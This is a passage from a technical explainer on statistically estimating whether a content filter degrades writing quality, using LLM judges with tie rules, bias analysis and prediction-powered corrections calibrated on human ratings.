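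These rules can give different preference rates for the same texts. Suppose a filter rejects 27% of completions, and a judge compares 100 mixed pairs. It gives the accepted completion a 90% chance of winning in 10 pairs, 55% in 30, 45% in 40 and 10% in 20. Swapping the order changes its pick in 28 of the 70 close pairs, those at 55% or 45%. It had first picked the accepted completion in 12 of these and the rejected one in 16. Given a tie option, it declares 10 ties, 4 in pairs where it had first picked the accepted completion and 6 where it had first picked the rejected one.

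| Rule | Wins | Ties | Losses | *w* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must pick, one order | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 47.3% |
| Tie option | 36 | 10 | 54 | 41% | 47.6% |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 28 | 28 | 44 | 42% | 47.8% |
| Tie if the probability is 40–60% | 10 | 70 | 20 | 45% | 48.7% |
| Average of the probabilities | – | – | – | 45.5% | 48.8% |

With a 48% minimum, this filter fails under the first three rules and passes under the last two.

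Giving half credit when the judge's choice changes with the order is the same as averaging its results from the two orders. In the example, the accepted completion wins 40 times in one order and 44 in the other, an average of 42. Averaging removes a constant preference for one position, but it can also hide real differences. For example, a judge that always picked the first text would give every filter 50%.

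Cao and colleagues drop these ties because they want only clear examples for training a model. But dropping them from a preference rate would be a mistake, for the same reason as with human ties. Here, dropping them would lower *w* to 38.9% and the preference rate to 47.0%.

Averaging the probabilities avoids ties but works only if the probabilities are accurate. Landesberg checked this on 490 pairs. When GPT-5's token probabilities implied a 98% chance that the first response was better, it was better only 61% of the time. The probabilities GPT-5 gave when asked to state one were more accurate. When these averaged 88%, the first response was better 76% of the time. No rule is right for every judge, so a team should choose one before it looks at any filter's result and check it against human ratings.

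### When the judge and the filter make the same mistakes

Random mistakes make a filter look closer to harmless than it is. Mistakes that depend on what the filter rejects can move the estimate in either direction. The error in the preference rate is

(1 − *a*)(*w*<sub>J</sub> − *w*).

Suppose a team builds its injury classifier and its judge from the same language model and trains them on the same stories. Both may be biased against tense scenes, so that the filter wrongly rejects many tense sentences and the judge gives those sentences low scores. If readers prefer the accepted text to the rejected text 40% of the time but the judge picks it 56% of the time, a filter that rejects 27% of completions scores 47.3% with readers and 51.6% with the judge, whose score would wrongly suggest that the filter had improved the writing.

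A judge and a filter can also respond to the same feature even if their training is unrelated. Longer sentences have more room for an injury, so an injury filter may reject more of them. Fein and colleagues found that a reward model trained on pairs they hadn't balanced for length strongly favored longer stories. If the rejected completion is longer in 60% of mixed pairs, readers don't care about length, and the judge always picks the longer text, *w*<sub>J</sub> is 40% when *w* is 50%. A harmless filter would score 47.3%.

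Checking the judge on random pairs of stored completions can easily miss this bias. Neither completion in a random pair has a special role, so win rates average 50% by symmetry for both the judge and the readers. High agreement limits how large the bias can be but doesn't show its direction. The team has to compare the judge with people on mixed pairs, separately for each filter it tests.

The problem is most severe when the judge also selects the outputs. In an early case, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, compared the scores from such a judge with live user behavior at Nextdoor, a neighborhood social network. They generated several subject lines for each notification email and sent the one that a reward model scored highest. The model, trained on about 50,000 comparisons of click rates, predicted the more popular subject line 66.85% of the time.

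Offline, the selected subject lines scored 1.18 times as high with two candidates as with one, and 1.42 times as high with five. In live tests, however, choosing among more than two candidates showed no promising gain over choosing between two. Zeng and colleagues suggest that random noise may have hidden an improvement, because that test lacked part of their usual setup. The offline result is weak evidence either way, because the highest of five scores is on average higher than the highest of two even if the scores are random.

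The reward model was still useful. In live tests, the only way to measure how much it helped, using it to choose between a generated subject line and the first words of the post raised the number of user sessions by 1%. Sending the generated subject lines without this check lowered the number of sessions by 2.8%.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

The correction starts with the judge's average over many pairs and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a smaller set that people also rated:

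corrected estimate = judge's average on all pairs + (human average − judge's average) on the labeled pairs.

Suppose the judge compares 10,000 mixed pairs and gives the accepted completions an average of 0.52. People and the judge both rate another 500 pairs, where the human average is 0.48 and the judge's is 0.51. The judge was 0.03 too generous on the labeled pairs, so the corrected estimate is

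0.52 + (0.48 − 0.51) = 0.49.

With 27% of completions rejected, a *w* of 0.49 gives a preference rate of 49.7%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to pairwise comparisons of language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. If the labeled pairs are a random sample from the same population as the unlabeled pairs, the judge's error is the same on average in both sets and cancels out. The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge makes the same mistakes as the filter or answers at random, though a bad judge makes it less precise.

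If *N* is the number of pairs that only the judge compares and *n* is the number that people also rate, the variance is

Var(judge's score)/*N* + Var(human score − judge's score)/*n*.

The first term is small because judge comparisons are cheap enough to collect in large numbers. The second depends on how often people and the judge disagree. Suppose they agree on 78% of pairs, with no ties. The estimate of 0.49 then has a margin of error of 4.2 points, which becomes 1.1 points for the preference rate. The 500 human ratings alone would have given margins of 4.4 and 1.2 points, so the 10,000 judge comparisons add very little precision.

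### When does the correction save labels?

The simple correction can be worse than using no judge. If each side wins half the time and there are no ties, a human score has a variance of 0.25. The difference between the human and judge scores has a variance equal to their rate of disagreement, as long as the judge isn't biased toward one side. A judge that must pick a winner therefore has to agree with people more than 75% of the time before it saves any labels. The best off-the-shelf judge in LitBench agreed with people 73% of the time, so it would have made the estimate noisier.

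Zhou and colleagues avoid this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. Their estimate is

human average − *α*(judge's average on the labeled pairs − judge's average on all pairs),

where *α* is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. The simple correction is the case *α* = 1. With *α* = 0.5, the example would give 0.48 − 0.5(0.51 − 0.52) = 0.485.

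If the judge compares an unlimited number of pairs, the best weight reduces the variance to (1 − *ρ*²) times that of human ratings alone, where *ρ* is the correlation between the human and judge scores, so the share of labels saved is *ρ*². The table shows how many human ratings give the same precision as 1,000 without a judge, again assuming no ties and evenly matched sides.

| Agreement with people | Simple correction | Best weight |
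|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,600 | 960 |
| 73% | 1,080 | 788 |
| 78% | 880 | 686 |
| 90% | 400 | 360 |

Zhou and colleagues measured smaller savings, of up to 12.2% with an off-the-shelf judge and up to 24.8% with one they fine-tuned on human comparisons of other models. In Redwood's direct evaluation, about 1,350 of the 5,000 pairs for each filter needed a human rating. Savings of this size would cut that to about 1,185 or 1,015. The true saving would probably be smaller, because Zhou and colleagues compared different language models, whose responses are easier to tell apart. A team can check the likely saving in advance by estimating *ρ* from a few dozen or a few hundred labeled pairs.

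The team can raise *ρ* by fine-tuning a judge on the stored comparisons, but as with a classifier, it has to keep the prompts it uses for the correction out of the training data.

Other recent work also finds that the benefit is conditional. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that, for a fixed number of human labels, a corrected judge gives lower variance than human ratings alone only for certain combinations of the judge's accuracy and the true rate. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a classifier to predict where a judge and people will agree, and tests its method on win rates from about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots. It excludes ties and makes the judge pick a winner, so its win rates aren't directly comparable with *Q*.

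The correction must also average over prompts in the same way as the preference rate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses a similar mismatch in search engines, where people label individual documents but the quality measure applies to a whole query. For a filter, the simplest solution is to draw one filtered and one unfiltered completion per prompt, as in the procedure above. A team that reuses several stored pairs per prompt should give each human-minus-judge difference the same weight its pair has in the final estimate.

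### Which pairs should people rate?

Asking people only about the pairs where the judge is unsure can reduce the number of human labels, but it leaves the judge's confident mistakes uncorrected, including any it shares with the filter. Mohankumar and Khapra used this approach to find the best of several text-generation systems. Combined with a method that drops weak systems early, it reduced the number of human ratings by 89% on average, on top of the savings from choosing which systems to compare. Finding the best system is easier than measuring a loss of one or two points, because small errors often don't change which system is best.

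Landesberg found that GPT-5's confidence, measured as the gap between its top two scores, had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether its choice was right. Collecting more labels where the gap was small made a corrected estimate of recovery less precise than random sampling did, with 1.2 times the variance when a quarter of the prompts had labels and twice the variance when half did. With randomly sampled labels for a tenth of the prompts, the estimate was 23.2%, close to the 21.0% from the full data, though the interval was wide, from 17.3% to 29.1%.

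A team can still collect more ratings where it expects the judge to be wrong, as long as it chooses pairs at random with known probabilities and weights each rating by one over the pair's probability of being chosen. Suppose there are 200 mixed pairs from fight scenes, where the judge is 6 points too generous, and 800 from other scenes, where it is right on average. People rate a random half of the fight-scene pairs and a random tenth of the others. A plain average over the 180 rated pairs would give an error of 3.3 points. With weights of 2 and 10, the estimate is the correct 1.2 points.

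In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend this to studies that choose which comparisons to collect based on earlier results. Their method adjusts the judge's weight automatically, so in large samples the estimate is never less precise than the same method's estimate without a judge. In simulations, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% by favoring cheaper comparisons. They also prove that with an imperfect judge, a study's results aren't valid if its random sampling of human comparisons falls to zero.

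This matters most for prompts where no stored completion passes the filter. Without new ratings, the correction for the judge's error has to come from other prompts, where that error may be different. The team would need to generate more completions for at least a random sample of these prompts until some pass, and have people rate those.
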